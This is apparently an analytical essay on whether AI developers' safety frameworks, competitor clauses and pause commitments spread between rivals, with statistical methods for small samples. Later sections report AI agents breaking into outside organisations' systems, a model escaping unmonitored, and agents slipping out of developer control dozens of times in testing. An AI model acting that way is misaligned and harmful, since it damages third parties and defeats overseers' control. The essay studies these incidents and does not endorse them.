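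Safety frameworks suit this method because they have version numbers and dates. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Its board must also approve every change, so the company decides on changes some time before it publishes them. Researchers can use the publication date to study how rivals reacted to Anthropic, but that date is too late for studying what Anthropic was reacting to.

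### From Anthropic's framework to Meta's

Anthropic's first framework took effect on 19 September 2023. Other developers took between three and 17 months to publish theirs.

| Event | Date | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first framework | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind's first framework | 17 May 2024 | 8 |
| Companies' joint pledge at the AI summit in Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 8 |
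| First frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI | February 2025 | 17 |
| AI summit in Paris, the deadline set in Seoul | 10–11 February 2025 | 17 |

In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Four companies with very different products then published one in the month of the deadline. The joint pledge explains Meta's timing much better than Anthropic's example does, because companies simply following Anthropic would have had no reason to all publish in the same month, almost a year and a half after Anthropic did. Zhipu AI also signed the pledge but still had no published framework in July 2026.

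Anthropic may nevertheless have influenced Meta through the pledge. Its signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. Anthropic had published a framework with this design eight months earlier.

But others helped Anthropic develop the design. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023. METR then published advice for developers in general. A second company that adopted the idea might have been following Anthropic or listening to the same people.

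The case for contagion is stronger for OpenAI and Google DeepMind than for Meta, because both published their policies before the Seoul pledge. Anthropic says both followed "within a few months", but Google took eight. Google also published four days before the summit, when it presumably knew what it was about to sign.

OpenAI moved faster, announcing by late October 2023 that it was writing its own policy, five weeks after Anthropic's appeared on 19 September. It had time to react to Anthropic, but the British government had also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI's policy rated each risk on a scale from low to critical, while Anthropic's defined numbered safety levels with safeguards for each. OpenAI therefore didn't copy Anthropic's text, though it may have copied the decision to have such a policy. Knowing when OpenAI began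 drafting would help most to settle this. If it began before 19 September, Anthropic's example can have affected only the content or timing.

Later documents show the law's influence more clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written for "specific regulatory obligations". It covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the four risks that the European Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess. Because OpenAI had already dropped the subject from its own framework, regulation explains its return better than a change of mind or a rival's example. A researcher who merged the two documents into one "OpenAI policy" could mistake this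 for upward contagion from Google, whose framework covered manipulation from September 2025.

### The wording of competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival. These clauses are unusual evidence because they describe in advance how a company might respond to its rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in a GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

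| Company | First appearance | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 for emergencies; October 2024 more broadly | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | February 2025 | A risk is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
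| Microsoft | February 2025 | Counts a model's help "over and above currently available tools and information" |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |

Only Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's clauses explicitly make safeguards depend on how well others protect their models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead ask how much danger their own models add to what is already available, which may include rivals' models.

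Anthropic was the first of the three companies to include a clause allowing it to loosen its safeguards in response to another developer's conduct. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. OpenAI's 2023 framework and Google's 2024 framework had no such clause. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google added a clause less than four months later, and OpenAI added one ten weeks after Google. This order is consistent with the practice spreading from Anthropic, the company best known for caution, to its rivals.

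METR may again have been a common source. In 2023 it advised developers to leave themselves some flexibility, so that cautious companies would not slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky went further in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment on 13 September 2024, suggesting that a company might stop keeping its commitments if a developer without similar ones was close to building more capable models. Anthropic widened its clause a month later, around the time Karnofsky, by his own account, began to spend much of his time advising the company.

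Comparing the texts helps a little in tracing the source of OpenAI's clause. METR's model clause lets a company keep building more powerful models if it judges other developers' risks to be unacceptable and admits that continuing is no longer safe. The clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted instead let a company lower its own safeguards if a rival's model passes a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could have taken this structure from Anthropic, but it could also have arrived at it independently, since both frameworks already consisted of thresholds and safeguards.

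OpenAI added conditions in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove that they are stronger. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation, but set no minimum.

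These details affect how far a cut could spread. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, most developers were at 80, and one released a dangerous model at 40, the others could drop to 41 under OpenAI's rule and to 40 or lower under Anthropic's 2024 wording. Neither clause required a company to do anything when a rival became stricter. A developer that changed its safeguards only by using its clause, and did so whenever it could, would follow its rivals' cuts but not their improvements, which is the lopsided pattern Konisky looked for among American states.

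The companies argue that strong safeguards do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that a company must make three difficult judgments before relying on this argument: that the rival's model is as capable as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having established whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, which makes them look less careful than they are.

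Even if the company is right about its rival, total risk may rise. A terrorist may not know about the laxer model, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help by combining two models than from either alone. Accidents such as bad medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the chances are independent, the combined probability is

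1 − 0.99² = 1.99%,

almost double the original risk. They also describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which each company correctly judges its own increase to be small but nobody adds up the increases.

In September 2025 Google deleted the sentence that tied its protocols to other developers' conduct, but it kept milder language saying it may reduce security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

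Anthropic turned its clause around in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will at least match their overall protection, and will delay if it has to.
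- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower, and now starts from a lower level that it may raise. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often happen. The old clause kept its safeguards in place unless it could establish that a rival was careless. Under the new appendix, Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so it has no such duty when it is unsure. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still contained the appendix.

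### Whether a company has used its clause

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause, and Williams and colleagues, who reviewed the clauses in October 2025, report no instance. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not invoked it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while less careful rivals continued, had "not yet arisen".

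Rivals' conduct can still affect a company's safeguards when the company doesn't formally invoke a competitor clause. Under OpenAI's framework, one factor its internal safety advisory group considers when judging whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' dangerous models and the public evidence of how well those companies protect them. This is part of the ordinary review, which doesn't carry the competitor clause's requirement to announce an adjustment. If the group accepted a weaker safeguard because a rival's model was already available, outsiders might see only that OpenAI had found the safeguards sufficient.

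Meta's wording makes such an effect even harder to detect. Suppose a new Meta model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but a rival's public model could too. The attack no longer depends on Meta's "particular model", so the risk is not critical under Meta's definition. The rival's release has changed Meta's obligations, but Meta has not lowered any safeguard and has nothing to announce. To find such cases, a researcher would need the risk assessments and would have to work out what Meta would have concluded without the rival's model.

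The clauses show that companies consider reacting to their rivals, and that some expect to react by lowering their safety standards. They don't show how strongly a company would react, because a company may include a clause as a precaution and never use it, and a company without one can rewrite its framework.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Signatories of the Seoul pledge promised to publish a framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts", as Axios reported. Several of the changes came before Anthropic's decision of February 2026, which critics often treat as the turning point.

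| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens the clause that lets it lower safeguards |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes its protocols depend partly on other developers |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds a competitor clause |
| Between February 2025 and June 2026 | Meta | Weakens its commitment, according to the reviewers |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the implied promise to pause |

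Meta's change could have come at any time between its first framework and the day the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's decision. Google and OpenAI made their commitments more conditional about a year before that decision, so it can't have caused those changes. Anthropic's wider clause of October 2024 could have, but so could METR's advice or Karnofsky's essay, which were available to all three companies.

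The size of OpenAI's change is also open to dispute, because much of the apparent loosening on high-risk models came from a change in what the risk labels measure. The 2023 framework measured risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if its safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". In 2025 it began to apply the labels to a model's capabilities instead, and removed "low" and "medium" altogether. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions. It also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had released something similar, and this provision was new.

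Anthropic's own decision is unusually well documented, because both the company and the person who led the change explained it. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests had left it unsure whether its models were dangerous, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had shown little interest in regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone. In the new policy, Anthropic puts more weight on competition, warning that if careful developers paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in an interview with Time that PC Gamer quoted, saying it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

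These statements are nearly conclusive evidence of the influence of competition, but weaker evidence of contagion, which requires a rival to have changed its safety practice. Kaplan was talking about how fast rivals were moving. Anthropic named no company that had cut its safeguards, and was preparing for a situation it expected but had not yet seen.

Karnofsky's account also counts against the idea that another company's policy started the process. He wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began around February 2025, about two months before OpenAI added its clause. OpenAI's example could have made his colleagues more willing to agree, but it probably did not give him the idea. Google and Meta published their conditional frameworks in February 2025, so the dates don't rule out their influence.

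Karnofsky's reasons were mainly about how the old policy worked inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years its models would reach thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could have enormous consequences, and he believed this was distorting their risk assessments. He also says he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although the policy he helped to write justifies the change as a response to a "collective action problem". A coder who recorded only the official reason would miss that people in the same company can support a decision for different reasons.

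Karnofsky writes that a slowdown might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would behave similarly, but he considers that implausible. This suggests that rivals' expected behaviour mattered in Anthropic's decision not to keep its promise, but not that any one rival's decision caused it. In the same week, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department over military uses of its models. The dispute could have affected when Anthropic published, but the rewriting had been under way much too long for the dispute to have started it.

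How much Anthropic weakened its practice depends partly on what it had promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. Both may be right, since the written policy contained an exception that employees might not have mentioned in conversation. But the change would be recorded differently depending on which account is used. On the critic's account, Anthropic moved from an unconditional promise to none, while on Karnofsky's it made an existing exception more prominent and stopped implying that it would pause. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it could do without any policy.

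The best test of downward contagion from Anthropic is what its rivals did next. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework and described stricter measures. But it had just suffered a serious security failure, so the announcement is weak evidence of how it would otherwise have reacted to Anthropic.

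### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. This would include offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Altman called such access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would provide it too.

This is the clearest public reaction in any of these cases. Amodei announced a specific practice, and within days Altman mentioned it by name and promised to match it. No law or summit deadline required OpenAI to respond that week. Altman's public promise therefore very probably depended on Amodei's announcement, at least in timing and wording.

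Whether OpenAI would have admitted evaluators anyway is much less certain. It said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so the companies may have considered the idea together before Amodei published it. OpenAI and Anthropic also faced common pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and both companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer. Notes from the companies' talks would show who first proposed embedded evaluators and whether OpenAI had agreed before 12 September.

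Anthropic had also taken earlier steps toward its pledge. Its February policy required an outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, and the company said it was already running trials. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Embedded evaluators would have much more access than reviewers of a finished report, but Anthropic had been moving toward outside scrutiny for months before it could have expected OpenAI to follow.

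Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's wider plan, in which the leading companies would agree on common standards and limits with the help of an exemption from competition law. He argued that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, said the evaluators' access would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies made firm, public commitments.

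Thezvi judged that, by December, neither company had delivered the full access it had promised. Badges and laptops are easy to provide, but evaluators with an employee's access could also read internal discussions, inspect models still in training and learn of planned releases before the company had committed to them. A fair comparison of what each company promised and delivered would record when the evaluators started, which systems they could open, whom they could question and what they could publish without permission.

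The shortfall could also spread. Altman promised to do the same as Anthropic, which makes Anthropic's conduct the obvious standard for OpenAI's. If Anthropic keeps its most sensitive research closed to evaluators, OpenAI can do so too and still claim to have matched it. But both companies have secrets to protect, and each could have limited access independently. Knowing which company imposed each restriction first would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if one company allowed a kind of access and then withdrew it after learning that the other did not allow it.

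### The pauses after the July 2026 breaches

OpenAI paused in August 2026, and Anthropic did so at about the same time, after each discovered that its own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The timing looks like restraint spreading, but each company may have been responding to its own discovery.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| From April | | Models breach outside organisations during misconfigured tests |
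| 11–13 July | Agents attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test | |
| 20 July | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible | |
| 30 July | | Discloses breaches of three organisations |
| 7 August | Says its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities and pauses some work | |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | |
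| 28 August | Starts the largest run | |
| 31 August | | Says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |

The account of OpenAI's pause comes from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and from OpenAI's own reports. Anadolu Agency reported the details of Anthropic's breaches, and Anthropic described its pause in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

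The public dates don't show which company paused first. OpenAI announced its pause 13 days before Anthropic did, but on 31 August Anthropic described a pause of several weeks, which had probably begun by the middle of the month. A researcher relying on the announcements would treat OpenAI as the leader, but internal records might show that Anthropic paused first or that the two companies paused within days of each other.

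The work each company stopped is more revealing, and it fits a parallel response better than imitation. Anthropic's breaches had happened during cyber evaluations, and it halted external evaluations of that kind. OpenAI suspended many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity, along with part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It had two reasons of its own, the attack on Hugging Face and its finding about Astra's capabilities. Each company stopped activities connected with its own failures, whereas a company merely imitating the other might have suspended similar work whether or not that work had caused its own problem.

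OpenAI's executives also explained the new controls as a response to danger. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research, said that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An executive would probably give this reason even if competitors had influenced the decision, so the company's earlier documents are better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level. When it announced the new version in August 2026, it had just concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Roughly a year before the earliest of the breaches, therefore, OpenAI already planned to revise its policy at about this point.

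The case for influence is stronger at an earlier step. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but it reported them only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, or at least to look harder. Anthropic then found breaches that gave it a reason to pause. If OpenAI had kept its discovery secret, Anthropic might have continued the same tests for longer.

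On this account, the checking of past tests was the practice that spread, and it spread through learning. OpenAI's disclosure counts as a safety practice, while the attack was an incident that would have alarmed any developer that heard of it. It is hard to tell which of the two Anthropic was responding to, because Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI identified the attacker. If Anthropic began its search between 16 and 20 July, it was responding to the attack. If it began after OpenAI accepted responsibility, the disclosure is the more likely cause. The start date of that search would be more useful to a study of contagion than the start dates of both pauses.

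OpenAI's announcement may also have influenced Anthropic's, even if its pause did not. After OpenAI told the public what it was suspending, customers and staff could ask Anthropic what it had done about its own breaches. Anthropic may have written its post at the end of August partly to answer that question. In that case, Anthropic would have followed OpenAI's example in disclosing its pause, though each company had decided for itself to stop the work.

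A developer that had suffered no breach would provide a cleaner test, because its own failure couldn't explain a pause. But its release dates wouldn't show such a pause, so a researcher would need its training and testing records.

Rivals' response to OpenAI's new monitoring may be easier to interpret. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It now requires its most capable training runs to be monitored token by token (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). This adds about 20% to computing costs, so a rival is unlikely to adopt it just for show. If a developer with no similar breach introduced the same monitoring soon after OpenAI published the technical details, and before any regulator required it, that would be good evidence of upward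 contagion through learning.

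## What so few companies can show

A researcher could turn the policy histories into a dataset with one row for each company in each quarter. Six companies over ten quarters would fill 60 rows. If the companies tend to change their practices at the same time, many of those rows repeat the same information, and 60 may not be enough for a statistical test.

### Sixty rows and ten quarters

In an invented example, six firms all watch one larger rival for ten quarters. Four of the ten quarters come right after the rival has weakened a safety practice. The six firms weaken their own practices eight times in total, six of them in those four quarters. If the rival had no influence, we would expect about three of the eight to fall in those quarters.

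Suppose first that all 60 firm-quarters are independent. Of these, 24 are exposed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that at least six of eight randomly placed weakenings land in exposed firm-quarters is

[C(24,6) × C(36,2) + C(24,7) × C(36,1) + C(24,8)] / C(60,8) = 0.038.

That is below the usual 5% limit, so the researcher would report a significant effect.

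Now suppose that the eight weakenings happened in only three quarters, as 3, 3 and 2, and that both threes fell in exposed quarters. Something evidently moved several firms at once, so a fair test should reshuffle whole quarters and keep each quarter's weakenings together. A reshuffle matches the real result only if both threes land in exposed quarters, since 3 + 2 is only five. The chance of that is

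4/10 × 3/9 = 0.13.

With this clustering, the result would have been significant only if all eight weakenings had fallen in exposed quarters (p = 0.033). If they had fallen in two quarters, four in each, even a perfect match with the rival would have given p = 0.13, so no result could have been significant.

The Moulton factor measures how much information such clustering destroys. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, define it as the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a researcher would calculate by assuming independence. In the simplest case it equals

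1 + (M − 1)ρ,

where M is the number of rows in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Here each quarter is a cluster of six firms, ρ is about 0.28 and the factor is 2.4, so the 60 rows are worth about 25 independent ones. Doubling the number of firms would hardly help. At the same correlation, 120 rows would be worth about 29, and no number of extra firms could raise the total above 36. Only more quarters would.

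Economists usually correct for clustering with standard errors that allow any correlation within a cluster. The correction assumes that clusters are independent, and it works best when there are many. Clustering by quarter gives only ten clusters, and they aren't independent if a policy lasts for years. Clustering by company gives only six, and it assumes that the companies don't affect each other, which is what the study is trying to find out.

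The correction is least reliable when only a few clusters experienced the event under study. MacKinnon and colleagues report that most methods then find effects far too often. The method they usually recommend, the wild cluster bootstrap, simulates new datasets by randomly reversing the sign of each cluster's unexplained variation. In this situation it finds effects too rarely, and with a single affected cluster it may almost never find one. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that, when there are few clusters, the bootstrap seems to need them to be alike in rather restrictive ways, and companies such as Meta and Anthropic are not very alike.

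### How strong an effect would have to be

The editions of the AI Safety Index supply 21 changes in company scores. If all 21 were independent, a researcher could work out how strong a correlation between rivals' changes would have to be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. The smallest such correlation, r, satisfies approximately

atanh(r) = (1.96 + 0.84)/√(n − 3),

where n is the number of changes and atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is a standard transformation of correlations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With n = 21, r is 0.58.

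| Independent changes | Smallest correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.25 |

In the simple race model, the reaction slope was 0.25. If rivals' changes vary as much as a company's own, the correlation is also 0.25. Detecting a correlation of that size reliably would take about 123 independent changes. Five companies rated twice a year would need about twelve years to produce that many.

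With 21 changes, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.25 only about one time in five. To be significant, the estimate would have to reach at least 0.43 by chance, so any significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. A non-significant result would be no evidence that the companies ignore one another.

The scores aren't independent either. The 21 changes come from three intervals between editions, about seven in each. If the correlation between changes in the same interval (ρ) were 0.3, the Moulton factor would be 2.8. The 21 changes would then provide only as much information as seven or eight independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise to about 0.87.

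### Reshuffled data, placebo dates and placebo outcomes

Permutation tests suit small samples because they don't rely on formulas that assume large ones. But they assume that every reshuffled version of the data was as likely as the original. Reshuffling quarters therefore assumes that the rival was equally likely to have weakened its practices before any four of the ten quarters. This assumption is false if weakenings cluster in a period of light regulation. Rotating the whole calendar preserves the clusters, but ten quarters allow only ten rotations, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1.

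*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) develops a test that assigns pretend treatments to untreated groups. In Hagemann's simulations, it performed well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. With six companies split that way, a plain permutation test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 possible splits. The placebo test could help measure the effect of a law that covered three developers but not three others. It is less useful for measuring whether safety practices spread between rivals, because every frontier developer hears of a rival's announcement on the same day, leaving no untreated group.

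Researchers can still compare a real event with placebo dates, when nothing happened. On 24 February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. A researcher could count how many rivals weakened their own promises in the next 90 days, then repeat the count from each placebo date. Two years contain only eight separate 90-day windows, so even if the real window had the most weakenings, the p-value would be 1/8. Moving the window forward a day at a time would create hundreds of placebo dates, but their windows would overlap and repeatedly include the same few events.

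A placebo outcome is a practice that a common shock would change but contagion would not. Suppose rivals loosened their promises to pause after Anthropic did, and also cut whistleblower protections, which Anthropic had left alone. A change in politics or finances would then be a better explanation than contagion. The comparison works only if the same shocks affect both practices, so the price of a chatbot subscription would make a poor placebo.

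Researchers can check their method of analysis in a similar way before they look at the real result. In the placebo regressions that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, a researcher repeatedly adds a randomly generated variable to the data and counts how often it comes out significant. With a sound test at the 5% level, this happens about 5% of the time. In the 60-row example, with the test that assumes independence, four quarters picked at random would come out significant 13% of the time.

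### Starting beliefs

A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, which is a stated range of beliefs about the reaction slope. If the slope estimated from the data is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3, the new central estimate is an average of 0.4 and the prior's central value, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation.

| Prior for the slope | After the data |
|---|---|
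| Sceptic: 0 ± 0.1 | 0.04 ± 0.09 |
| Undecided: 0 ± 0.3 | 0.20 ± 0.21 |
| Persuaded by the race model: 0.25 ± 0.15 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |

With data from so few companies, a sceptic and a believer in the contagion claim both end up close to their priors. Reporting both results shows how little the data add, which a single p-value would hide. But a researcher who picks the prior after seeing the data can reach almost any conclusion, so the priors have to be published first. A study should report results under several priors, including one written by a critic of the claim.

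### The weight of one document

Good documents can move a reader further than these data would. Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, set out guidelines for weighing them in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017). They treat a probability as the degree of belief that is reasonable given limited information. In an appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, they rework Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, replacing labels such as "hoop test" with explicit Bayesian reasoning. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under another. Then

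new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose developer B drops a safety test six weeks after developer A does. Either B followed A, or a new tool made the test redundant at both companies. An investigator then finds a memo, written before B's decision, that recommends dropping the test because A has done so and lost no customers.

Managers who were following A might well not have written that down, so this example assumes a probability of 0.30 that a memo citing A as the reason would exist under contagion. If the new tool were the real reason, someone might still have cited A to win an argument, so the assumed probability is 0.03. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. An investigator who had put the probability of contagion at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would raise it to 71%, or odds of 10 to 4, after finding the memo. If a thorough search had found no such memo, the likelihood ratio would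 have been 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, and the probability would have fallen only from 20% to 15%.

Both starting figures are judgments, and they affect the result. With 0.20 and 0.05, the ratio is 4 and the final probability is 50%. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) identifies such judgments as the main point of contention over Bayesian process tracing. It proposes calculating a range of ratios under stated assumptions and checking whether the evidence favours a hypothesis even under the most demanding ones.

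Documents can also repeat each other, as rows of data do. If three emails quote B's memo, it would be a bad mistake to multiply by another 10 for each email. Once the investigator has the memo, the emails are about as likely under either explanation, so their ratios are close to 1.

### Records from courts and investigators

Lawsuits over OpenAI's GPT-4o come closest to this kind of evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in 2025, alleging that Altman moved up the model's deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Later complaints, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, allege more specifically that Altman learned that Google would present Gemini on 14 May 2024 and ordered a launch on 13 May, cutting months of planned testing to a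 week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about testing and quotes an employee who said "We basically failed at the process."

These filings should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Some come from the same lawyers, and the one-week figure had already appeared in the Washington Post in July 2024. Lawyers for a bereaved family would probably repeat a damaging press report whether or not Google was the reason OpenAI hurried, so the allegation has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. OpenAI's launch calendar and test plan from before it knew Google's date would be much stronger evidence. Even those records might show only that competition shortened the tests, not that OpenAI was reacting to a change in Google's safety practice.

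Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company revealed more internal material. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) says that thousands of pages became public before the trial, including parts of depositions by Altman and other leading figures. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the evidence at trial included text messages, emails and a private journal kept by OpenAI's president.

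Some of the testimony concerned actual safety practice, which outsiders rarely see. Former board member Tasha McCauley said Altman had told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the company's deployment safety board, when only one had, according to Courthouse News. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip that kind of review, Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). If McCauley and Murati are right, a researcher who coded OpenAI's written review policy would have recorded checks that did not always happen. But in these reports neither witness linked the missing reviews to what a rival was doing.

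The trial wasn't designed to find such a connection. The judge told the lawyers that the jury would not hear arguments about AI causing human extinction (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The central question was whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and Musk, who owns a competing developer, lost the case.

Official inquiries have so far yielded less. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. California subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack and sued it on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog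 posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News, says that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Still, a researcher who used public incidents to explain why OpenAI tightened its safeguards would miss about two thirds of the cases, and might credit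 a rival for a change that an undisclosed incident had caused.

More records may follow, since at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But nearly all of this material concerns OpenAI. It could show OpenAI reacting to Google but not Google reacting to OpenAI, making OpenAI look like the follower only because more people had sued it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked at a Senate hearing on 30 September for more public disclosure of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Such disclosure would reduce this bias if it covered every developer.

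### Finding followers by searching for them

A researcher who already knows the history can produce apparent contagion without meaning to. Imagine ten occasions on which a developer weakened a practice, none of which affected anyone. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Someone who remembers the one striking case and writes only about that has in effect run all ten tests.

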